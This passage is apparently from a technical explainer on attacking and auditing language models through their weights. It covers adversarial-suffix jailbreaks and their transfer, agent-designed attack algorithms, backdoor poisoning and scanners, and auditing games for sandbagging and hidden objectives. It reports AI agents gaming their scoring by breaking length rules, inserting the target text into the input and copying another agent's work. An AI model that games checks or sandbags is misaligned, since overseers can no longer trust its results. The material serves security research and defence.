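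To test refusals, they used the opening words of a compliant answer as the target and let the model continue from there. The loss therefore doesn't directly measure whether the model complies, because a model can begin a compliant answer and then refuse. They also searched for a single suffix, text added to the end of a request, that would work on 25 harmful requests at once. The best suffix for Llama 2 worked on 84 of 100 new requests.

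### Attacks that carry over to other models

To test transfer, Zou and colleagues built suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and added them to 388 harmful requests sent to closed models. The table shows the percentage of requests each model complied with.

| Closed model | No attack | One suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
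| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

In the last column, the attacker had several chances at each request. The PaLM-2 figures are even more favorable to the attacker, because a request counted as a success if any of eight responses complied. The single-suffix results were still a surprise in 2023, since the attackers had never seen the closed models' weights. Zou and colleagues told the companies before publishing.

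Others soon found transfer much less dependable. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search with the same groups of source models and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful answers, using a trained classifier instead of checking for stock refusal phrases. The average increase was zero for three of the models, including Llama 2 7B. Suffixes did not transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 in either direction. Meade and colleagues reproduced the GPT-3.5 result but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

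Meade and colleagues also noticed that the resistant models had all gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained only to imitate example answers were much easier to attack. But in Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, gradient search succeeded more often against Tulu3 after preference training than before it. Meade and colleagues also acknowledge that a failed search doesn't prove that no suffix exists.

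In 2026 papers, suffixes built on small open models rarely worked on newer closed ones. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes an improved gradient search that transferred from Vicuna to GPT-3.5 Turbo 82% of the time but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), suffixes built on the open model Qwen3-4B worked about a quarter to a third of the time on most larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the attacks compared in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) never succeeded against GPT-5, though the paper's own method succeeded 18.67% of the time.

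*SlotGCG* (2026) reports more success, with effective transfer from Vicuna 7B to closed models. The closed models it tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were all older than GPT-5. Attacks in ordinary language seem to transfer better than nonsense strings. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that conversations developed against an open model transferred to closed models at high rates, although OpenAI made the open model and two of the three closed ones.

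### What makes transfer more likely

Zou and colleagues suspected that their results on GPT-3.5 were partly due to its similarity to Vicuna, whose developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this idea on 20 open-weight models. They ran each of 10,329 adversarial inputs ten times on every model and checked whether the inputs that worked well on one model also worked on another.

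To compare two models, the researchers ran 10,000 harmless prompts through both and recorded the activations. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model, then measured the models' similarity by how much the lists overlapped. Strong attacks transferred well between all the highly similar pairs. They also transferred well between some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for strong transfer.

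A correlation like this could have another cause, such as shared training data, so Angell and colleagues deliberately made models more alike. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, which raised the overlap from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair. Attacks built on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. This supports the Vicuna explanation and means that a developer can't prevent transfer simply by withholding harmful answers. All the models tested were open and had at most 27 billion parameters, so the size of the effect on a leading closed model is unknown.

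In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied why some suffixes built for one harmful request also work on others. For each of four small open models, they built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. They also computed each model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. The suffixes that pushed the activations furthest away from this direction transferred best. An increase of one standard deviation in this push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 in Llama 3.2 and about 35 in Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one mattered little.

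To check that the push was a cause of the attack's success, Ball and colleagues changed the search to favour it. The success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, a real but small gain that leaves most failures unexplained. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which was harder to attack, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's did to Llama 3.2.

Transfer can also fail between closely related models. *Snare* (2026) found that suffixes lost much of their effect between a model and a lightly fine-tuned version of it, which is unexpected given the similarity findings. Transfer also depends on where the attack is applied. In experiments on image classifiers, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that changes to the input image could transfer, while changes to a network's internal activations hardly ever did. Different networks take the same images as input but represent them differently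 internally.

This also applies to harmless requests. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) reports that small token changes that disturbed open models' reasoning also disturbed GPT-4o's, more consistently on school mathematics than on common-sense questions.

### Searching without gradients

If the gradient is only a rough guide to text, a search might do as well without it. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, tested this with a method called RAILS, which uses only a model's raw next-token predictions. In each round, it makes 1,024 random changes to the current text, computes the loss for each and keeps the best.

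GCG and the basic version of RAILS each had a budget of about 250,000 tests per attack and used the same suffix length. On Llama 2 7B, RAILS succeeded 42% of the time (±4 points) and GCG 45% (±5 points), so the gradient made no measurable difference. It also adds little computation, because GCG computes it only once per round, alongside 512 ordinary runs.

The full version of RAILS reached 80% under the same budget. One of its additions is a stricter loss that counts later words of the target only once the earlier ones are right, but removing it lowered the result by only 3 points. The larger gain came from keeping a record of the search. At the end, RAILS picks 100 varied candidates from the record, not only those with the lowest loss, has the model answer each in full, and keeps the ones that a judge model marks as successes. This tests whether a promising opening leads to a harmful answer.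 The selection step does not depend on avoiding gradients and might well improve GCG too, but Nurlanov and colleagues do not report that test.

Because RAILS does not use gradients, it can score the same text on several models at once. Gradients are hard to combine across models, which often split text into different tokens. Suffixes built this way worked on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo (53.5% for GCG), 51.2% to Gemini 1.5 Pro (12.5% for GCG) and 22.0% to GPT-4 Turbo (19.5% for GCG).

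Those figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. The GPT-4 result comes from a different group of source models than the other two results, and that group did worse on GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 41 requests, in which case the lead over GCG on GPT-4 Turbo would be a single request. All three target models were old by 2026.

### Attack algorithms designed by AI agents

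People devised GCG and RAILS, but AI agents can now do some of this work. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents such as Claude Code were given more than 30 published attack methods, their results and a program that scored new methods under a fixed computing budget. An agent proposed a search algorithm for generating attack text, wrote the code, ran it, checked the score and tried again, usually for about 100 rounds.

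One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 harmful queries that the agent had not seen, the best published method made the model mislabel 48%, and the best agent-designed method made it mislabel 80%. A second, independent run reached 75% with a quite different algorithm, so the improvement was probably not luck.

In the other experiment, agents had to find text that made small open models output ten random tokens. The tokens were random so that the agents couldn't exploit the meaning of the words. The researchers then tested the resulting methods on a model and task the agents had never worked on. The methods had to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text, output the single word "Hacked". The best agent-designed methods succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 82% for the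 best published method after automatic tuning.

Most of the progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best loss on the random-token task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. The few new ideas were mainly ways to free a search that had got stuck. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, so researchers can get this kind of help without permission from a company that keeps its models closed.

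The agents also gamed the scoring. In one run, after Claude ran out of real improvements, it made the suffix longer than the rules allowed and tried many random seeds to find one that scored well. Its recorded score improved, but its results on unseen targets did not. GPT-5.5 found that it could place the target text in the input, and in another run it copied from a Claude agent sharing its GPUs. Anyone who uses agents to test a model therefore needs targets the agents can't see.

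### How much the weights still help

RAILS matched GCG without using gradients, but the winning methods in *Claudini* all use gradients, and they beat a library that included gradient-free searches. These results seem to conflict, probably because GCG makes poor use of the gradient. It uses the gradient only to make a shortlist, then picks from it at random. Several of the agents' best methods instead let each position hold a blend of many tokens, use the gradient to adjust the blend smoothly, and gradually settle on single tokens.

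RAILS doesn't use gradients, but while it is practical on a local copy of the model, it is much harder to run through a hosted service. A search of 600 rounds makes about 614,000 queries for each request and needs the model's raw predictions every time.

Attackers can find an attack that works without white-box access to a model. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, ready-made templates needed far less computation than gradient search. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), training an attacking model by trial and error against the closed model GPT-5.6-Terra raised the attacker's rate of success within ten attempts from 6.1% to 45.0%. White-box access is most useful when researchers want to know whether a particular defence holds, because they can aim the search at the defence itself.

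### Defences that hide the gradient

A defence can defeat gradient search without making the model any safer. Suppose the lender from the first example rounds every input to the nearest 0.25 before scoring it. The applicant's numbers, 1, 2 and 1, stay the same, and so does the score of −0.2. But rounding removes any tiny change to an input, so the gradient is zero and no longer shows which way to change the inputs. The model then looks robust when tested with gradient search.

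An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient. The weights then give the same directions as before, and the same moves of 0.15 lead to 1.15, 1.85 and 1.15. These round to 1.25, 1.75 and 1.25, which gives a score of 0.20, so the application goes through by a wider margin than it did without the defence.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand attackers with full access to the model, but seven relied on hidden gradients. New attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly. Under these attacks, four of the defences, when used alone, left the classifier with 0% accuracy. One of the two defences that did not hide gradients, a form of adversarial training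 (training a model on attacks), kept 47% accuracy.

Some defences hid the gradient with steps like rounding, where the slope is zero or undefined. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence forwards but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. Other defences altered the input at random, so the gradient from any one run was misleading, and the researchers averaged over many runs. A few passed the input through such a long chain of computation that the gradient became too small or too large to use. The researchers avoided the chain by rewriting the problem in terms of different variables.

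They also listed signs that a defence may be hiding gradients:

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One large step works better than many small ones | The longer search should do at least as well, so it has probably got stuck |
| Attacks without access to the model work better than attacks with it | Someone with full access can do everything an outsider can |
| Unlimited changes to the input do not always succeed | An attacker who can replace the whole image should always win |
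| Random sampling finds failures that gradient search misses | A working gradient should lead to those failures sooner |
| Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate | A larger allowance includes all the smaller changes |

Language models can show some of the same signs without any defence designed to cause them. In Nurlanov and colleagues' comparison, GCG succeeded on only 9.0% of requests to Llama 3 8B, while RAILS succeeded on 92.7% without using gradients. GCG had access to the gradient, but it was a poor guide to which tokens to swap. Part of the difference comes from RAILS's selection step, but a tester who relied on GCG alone would still have found only about a tenth as many failures as with RAILS.

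The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, designed against a specific defence by someone who knows how it works. Designing one takes skill and time, and the people who propose a defence have little reason to try hard to break it. *Claudini* proposes that every new defence should at least survive attacks developed by AI agents, which would make serious attempts routine and much less work. A defence that failed this test would clearly be weak, but passing would be less informative, because the agents took nearly all their ideas from published attacks and a new kind of defence may need a new kind of attack to break it.

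## Inspecting activations and weights for hidden behaviour

The searches described so far need a target, such as a harmful answer or the word "approve", so they are of little use for finding behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. For example, a model might quietly favour one country in policy discussions, or write insecure code only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. A researcher with the weights can look for signs of such behaviour in the model's activations or in the changes that fine-tuning made to its weights.

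### Three measurements

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. If the activations at some layer are the row of numbers h, the probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w · h means multiplying each activation by the matching number in w and adding the results. The researcher collects activations from examples with known labels, such as dishonest and honest answers, and trains w and b until p is near 1 for the dishonest answers and near 0 for the honest ones. The model's own weights stay fixed. Suppose h has only two numbers and training gives w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −3.9. Activations of (4, 5) then give p = 0.92, and activations of (2, 1) give p = 0.13.

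The second tool needs no training. The researcher averages the activations over two sets of inputs and subtracts:

v = mean of h over set A − mean of h over set B

If two dishonest answers have activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two honest ones have (0, 1) and (2, 1), the averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1). The difference, v = (3, 4), is a direction in activation space from honest answers towards dishonest ones.

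The third tool compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. One way is to run both on the same text and compare their predictions at every token, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p(i) log(p(i) / q(i))

The base model gives token i the probability p(i), and the fine-tuned model gives it q(i). If the two models agree on every token's probability, D is zero. If the base model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, D is about 0.51. The researcher averages D over all positions in the text.

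The other way is to compare the weights directly, layer by layer. Subtracting one set from the other gives ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base), a table of changes for each layer. The size of the change in a row is the square root of the sum of its squares, and a standard score shows how unusual that size is:

z = (size of this row's change − average size) / standard deviation of the sizes

If rows typically change by 0.010, with a standard deviation of 0.002, a row that changes by 0.050 has a z-score of 20 and is worth inspecting.

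### From correlation to cause

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it, and the probe may have learned something else that happened to accompany it in the training examples. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) encountered the second problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* when their deception probes raised false alarms on honest models that other researchers had trained to overuse double negatives.

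The way to find out is to change the activation and observe the output. A researcher can add the direction, h + αv, with α setting the strength, or remove it:

h′ = h − (h · u) u

where u is v scaled to a length of 1. In the example above, u is (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (2, 1) have a component of 2.0 along it, and removing this leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has none. If the behaviour disappears when the researcher removes the direction and appears when they add it, the direction probably helps to cause it.

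*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a test on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that continued English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the output language, so anyone choosing features to repair by detection alone could have chosen the wrong ones. Removing certain other features suppressed the language switch, and adding some of them caused it without the trigger.

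### Auditing games

To test whether this kind of access helps auditors, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and ask others to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known faults in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and then trained it not to reveal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found the hidden objective. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. The result is therefore stronger evidence that training data helps auditors than that weights do, and most open-weight releases do not include the data.

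In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent later attempted the same game with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions and tended to get stuck on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' game had a harder job because they also had to recognise honest models. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two were "sandbaggers", which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest models, some with odd but harmless behaviours. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, prompting the models and probing their activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all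 three honest models as sandbaggers. The probes did better than the black-box methods, which the red team had prepared for, but false alarms made the auditors doubt the probes.

In a second phase, the auditors could also fine-tune the models, and they classified two of the five correctly, where coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. Their most useful method was to fine-tune each model on a single correct answer from the test in question. This restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. The score means little with only one team and five models. The false alarms are more informative, because auditors of unfamiliar models will also encounter harmless oddities.

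AuditBench is large enough to compare tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in the open model Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that displayed it or on documents that described it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train each model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

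| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Many varied pieces of raw text for the model to continue | Outputs | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Many imposed openings for the model's own answer | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Outputs | 30.9% |
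| An "honesty" direction added to the activations | Activations | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools helped only on the easiest models, which were trained on documents with the weaker concealment. There, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations with the weaker concealment, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. With the stronger concealment, the rate was almost four percentage points lower with the tools than without them.

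Changing a model's activations can produce misleading results. Sheshadri and colleagues computed the honesty direction by subtracting activations on dishonest answers from those on honest ones at layer 40, then added it at every token. The altered models often admitted to misbehaviour that the originals did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. Any finding from altered activations therefore needs checking on the unaltered model.

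White-box tools did help in some cases. In one version of a model with a planted bias against regulating AI, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with sparse autoencoders. But it found it in 15 runs by having the model continue varied pieces of text. No white-box tool helped with another planted behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model kept inventing users from Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

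These results are not a fair comparison between outputs and activations. The three best tools gained nothing when the agent had to write the prompts itself (34.5% to 35.0%). They did better than the others when a second model wrote a large, varied set of prompts for the agent. The white-box tools had no such generator, although Sheshadri and colleagues did filter the output of some of them. A local copy of the model also helps with these three tools, because they require control over the raw text that goes into the model, which many hosted chat services do not allow.

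Other studies suggest that the value of inspecting a model's internals depends on how much its outputs reveal. *Pando* (2026) compares methods on models that explain their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, prompting matched or beat every white-box method. When they were missing or misleading, it helped to use gradients to measure which parts of the input affected the decision. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a language model with a calculation tool audited small simulated networks as well from queries alone as from the weights. By contrast, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box auditors failed to find a planted loyalty unless they knew whom it served.

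All of these games use planted behaviours, and Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) doubt that the results carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, they collected surprising behaviours that nobody had planted and asked agents to predict how a change to the prompt would change the model's response. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. For now, an auditor with limited time should start with many varied prompts and examine the activations when there is reason to think the model is hiding something.

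### A few hundred poisoned documents

Varied prompts are least likely to reveal a backdoor, because the behaviour stays hidden until the trigger appears. An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the developer's computers by publishing documents on the public web, where developers collect training text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

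They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted text as noticeably damaged if its perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

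Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 poisoned documents made up about 420,000, or 0.00016%. For the smallest model the share was 0.0035%, more than 20 times as high, but the attack worked about equally well. Adding more clean data therefore did not weaken the attack. Even if a developer publishes its training data, outsiders are unlikely to find so few documents by inspecting it. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) also point out this difficulty in *Can Open Be Too Open?*

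Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that switched the open model Pythia 6.9B from English to German, and again when they poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B. But writing gibberish is simple to learn, and a more complicated behaviour might need more poisoned examples. The largest model in the study is also much smaller than Kimi K3. When the researchers continued training the Pythia model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. A backdoor planted early in training might therefore not survive until the model is released.

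### Reconstructing a trigger from the model file

A poisoned model often memorises the examples that poisoned it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that takes advantage of this. It needs the model file but no clean copy for comparison, and it works in four steps:

1. Give the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue under 510 combinations of sampling settings. Poisoned models often output whole poisoned examples, trigger included.
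2. Look for pieces of text that recur in these outputs, and cut them into candidate triggers.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculate a score from the model's internal values. Keep the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts of three terms,

L = γA + δH + ζB

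with fixed numbers γ, δ and ζ to balance them. A measures attention, the mechanism by which a layer draws on earlier tokens. In poisoned models, the tokens of the trigger attend to one another while the rest of the prompt mostly ignores them, so A is low. H is the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ p(i) log p(i), which is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each have an entropy of 0.69, and two with 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.06. B is the average log probability that the model now gives to the answer it would have written without the candidate. It is low when the candidate has changed the answer completely.

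Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the Microsoft scanner on 41 models that repeated a fixed hateful sentence after the trigger, and it caught 36. In the other five, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third ranked it too low. BAIT, another scanner, had been tried on 125 language models according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). It caught fewer models of the same kind, for example 77% of those based on Llama 3.1 8B, while the Microsoft scanner caught 83%.

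Six models in a harder test wrote insecure code after the trigger, and the scanner detected five of them. For one of the five, the string it found looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Such accidental triggers are common, so the scanner can expose a poisoned model without recovering the exact phrase. In the smallest of the models with a fixed output, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

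The method raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the earlier formula for clean runs, its false-alarm rate could still be about 20%, which would be far too high for a site that hosts many thousands of models. The first three steps need no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the whole method this way, but in the fourth step they used one test for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. A scan for unknown behaviour would need a wider range of tests.

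Both sets of models had fixed phrases as triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was a topic, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes attempts to work out triggers of this kind from the model's internals, which succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

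An operator who can't find the trigger for a hidden behaviour may still be able to detect when that behaviour is triggered. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites linear probes that ranked a triggered case above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, even though their training examples did not contain the trigger. The paper cautions that this result comes from controlled models and may not hold for other model families.

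### Comparing a model with a trusted copy

Another danger, besides poisoned data, is that anyone can download an open-weight model, edit its weights and upload the result under a similar name. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, studied such edits on 18 models from 14 architecture families, with up to 31 billion parameters. Eight of the models produced the planted text under the first settings tried, and three more did so under other settings or with another trigger. Some edits did damage that users would notice, such as raising Phi-4-mini's perplexity on ordinary text from 33 to nearly 11,000.

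The edit with the least effect on ordinary outputs changed about 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.8 billion weights, or 0.0002%. Tanveer compared the edited model with the original token by token on eight ordinary prompts. The average KL divergence was 0.000015, and the two models agreed on the most likely token at every position. Two harmless fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed had a divergence of 0.057, nearly 4,000 times as much. Outputs on ordinary text would not have revealed the Phi-2 backdoor, but it stood out in the weights, where one row had a z-score of 226.

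That calculation needs a trusted copy of the original model. If the developer's own release contains the backdoor, subtracting that release from itself reveals nothing. Fine-tuning for an honest purpose also changes many rows. Tanveer fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 3B on poisoned data and another on harmless data by the same method. The weight test flagged both, with largest z scores of 14.6 and 14.1 respectively. Weight comparison is therefore most useful when a supposedly exact copy differs from the original in a few places.

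Tanveer's scanner can also run without a reference copy. It then tries unusual tokens as triggers, looks for anomalies in the activations, and searches the output for suspicious content, such as requests to start a program. In a test on 22 models, the scanner labelled 4 of the 5 backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". It never labelled a model "clean", so it can't be used to rule out a backdoor. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on these models, so its accuracy on new ones is unknown.

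Tanveer also ran a small test based on Microsoft's idea of making a model leak its training examples. The copy trained on poisoned data repeated its planted output in 31 of 39 runs, but never its trigger. A model with directly edited weights leaked neither its planted output nor its trigger. This makes sense, because it had no poisoned training examples to memorise. A user who doesn't know how a backdoor might have been inserted therefore needs more than one kind of scan.

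With enough reference models, a researcher may be able to identify part of the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measured how strongly the changes in a model's early layers act on each token in its vocabulary. The raw scores were nearly useless because they mostly reflected the base model. Even two unrelated, harmless fine-tuned models ranked the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculated a standard score for each token against a handful of clean models fine-tuned from the same base. The highest-scoring token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, one of which had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

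Khilar then tested whether the backdoor depends on the scanned weights by restoring them all to their original values. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The scanned weights contain a trace of the trigger, but the backdoor doesn't depend on them, so resetting them would not repair the model. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the scanning method can defeat it. The two models have only a few hundred million parameters each, and Khilar notes that the TrojAI programme concluded that weight analysis gets much worse on large models.

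### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses methods from cryptography to prove that better scanners would not help detect backdoors in some kinds of model. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it turn any rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

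They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An efficient test that flags 5% of honestly trained models would also flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, the usual standard in cryptography.

Their first result applies to any classifier and concerns auditors who can only query the model. It uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The backdoored model behaves differently only when its input contains a valid signature. To find even one such input, an auditor would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof does not cover auditors who can read the weights, and they might notice the part of the model that checks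 signatures.

The second result holds even when auditors have both the weights and the training data. It covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. The dishonest company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the program's random numbers. To tell these numbers from genuinely random ones, an auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe no efficient method can solve. For one of the two kinds of model, this difficulty relies on lattice problems, which cryptographers also use as a basis for encryption.

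Neither white-box proof applies to a transformer with dozens of trained layers. Khilar cites two later proofs that extend the result to other networks. One covers pretrained image models, and the other covers a class of deep networks and holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. In all of these proofs, the attacker constructs the weights or controls the training. Someone who can only add documents to the training data has much less power, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect statistical tests to catch backdoors from poisoned data.

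The proofs mean that a clean scan can't guarantee that a developer who controlled the whole training process was honest, so users of open-weight models still have to decide whether to trust that developer. But the proofs don't show that every backdoor can be hidden without drawbacks or is impossible to disable. The bank could supply the random numbers and require proof that the company used them. It could also add random noise to each application before the model scores it, which may disrupt the tiny hidden changes. But the bank would need to know roughly how large those changes are, and a company that expected the noise could plan for it. A little further training may not help either, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

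More encouragingly, Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender can recover the rule behind a backdoor if the attacker planted it with poisoned data consisting only of examples labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger". The defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The training process that installs the rule also learns it, so the defender can recover the rule by running the same process. Any rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant with them.

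Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the input, the attacker and the defender succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was as hard as a known cryptographic problem, both did no better than chance. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model has none. Kaneko expects these examples to come from security testing or from an investigation after an incident, so the result is most useful once somebody has seen the backdoor work.

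## Changing the weights to test whether safeguards last

Scanning a model's weights may reveal what somebody put there before release, but not how people could change the model afterwards. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model to answer requests it used to refuse, or teach it a new skill. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data.

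Developers have mostly tested the version they release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which describes a set of programs for testing models with and without their safeguards, found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models comprehensively test them with the safeguards removed. Meta, for example, generally publishes no quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

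Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. A test can measure how much data, computation and skill this takes, and how useful the model remains afterwards.

### Attacking a copy within a budget

In a tampering evaluation, the tester first decides what the attacker has: how many training examples, how much computation and how many attempts. Testers usually count computation in steps, each of which is one update to the weights based on a small batch of examples. They then modify a copy of the model and measure both its harmful behaviour, H, and its general ability, C. One way to define the worst case is

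worst case = highest H(modified copy) among attempts where C(modified copy) ≥ 0.9 × C(original)

The condition on C matters because heavy training on harmful examples can make a model much less capable. In one test, Qwen3-8B's score on general knowledge questions fell from 59% to 18% when the testers maximised harmfulness without limit. Under the 0.9 rule, a modified copy would have to score at least 53% to count.

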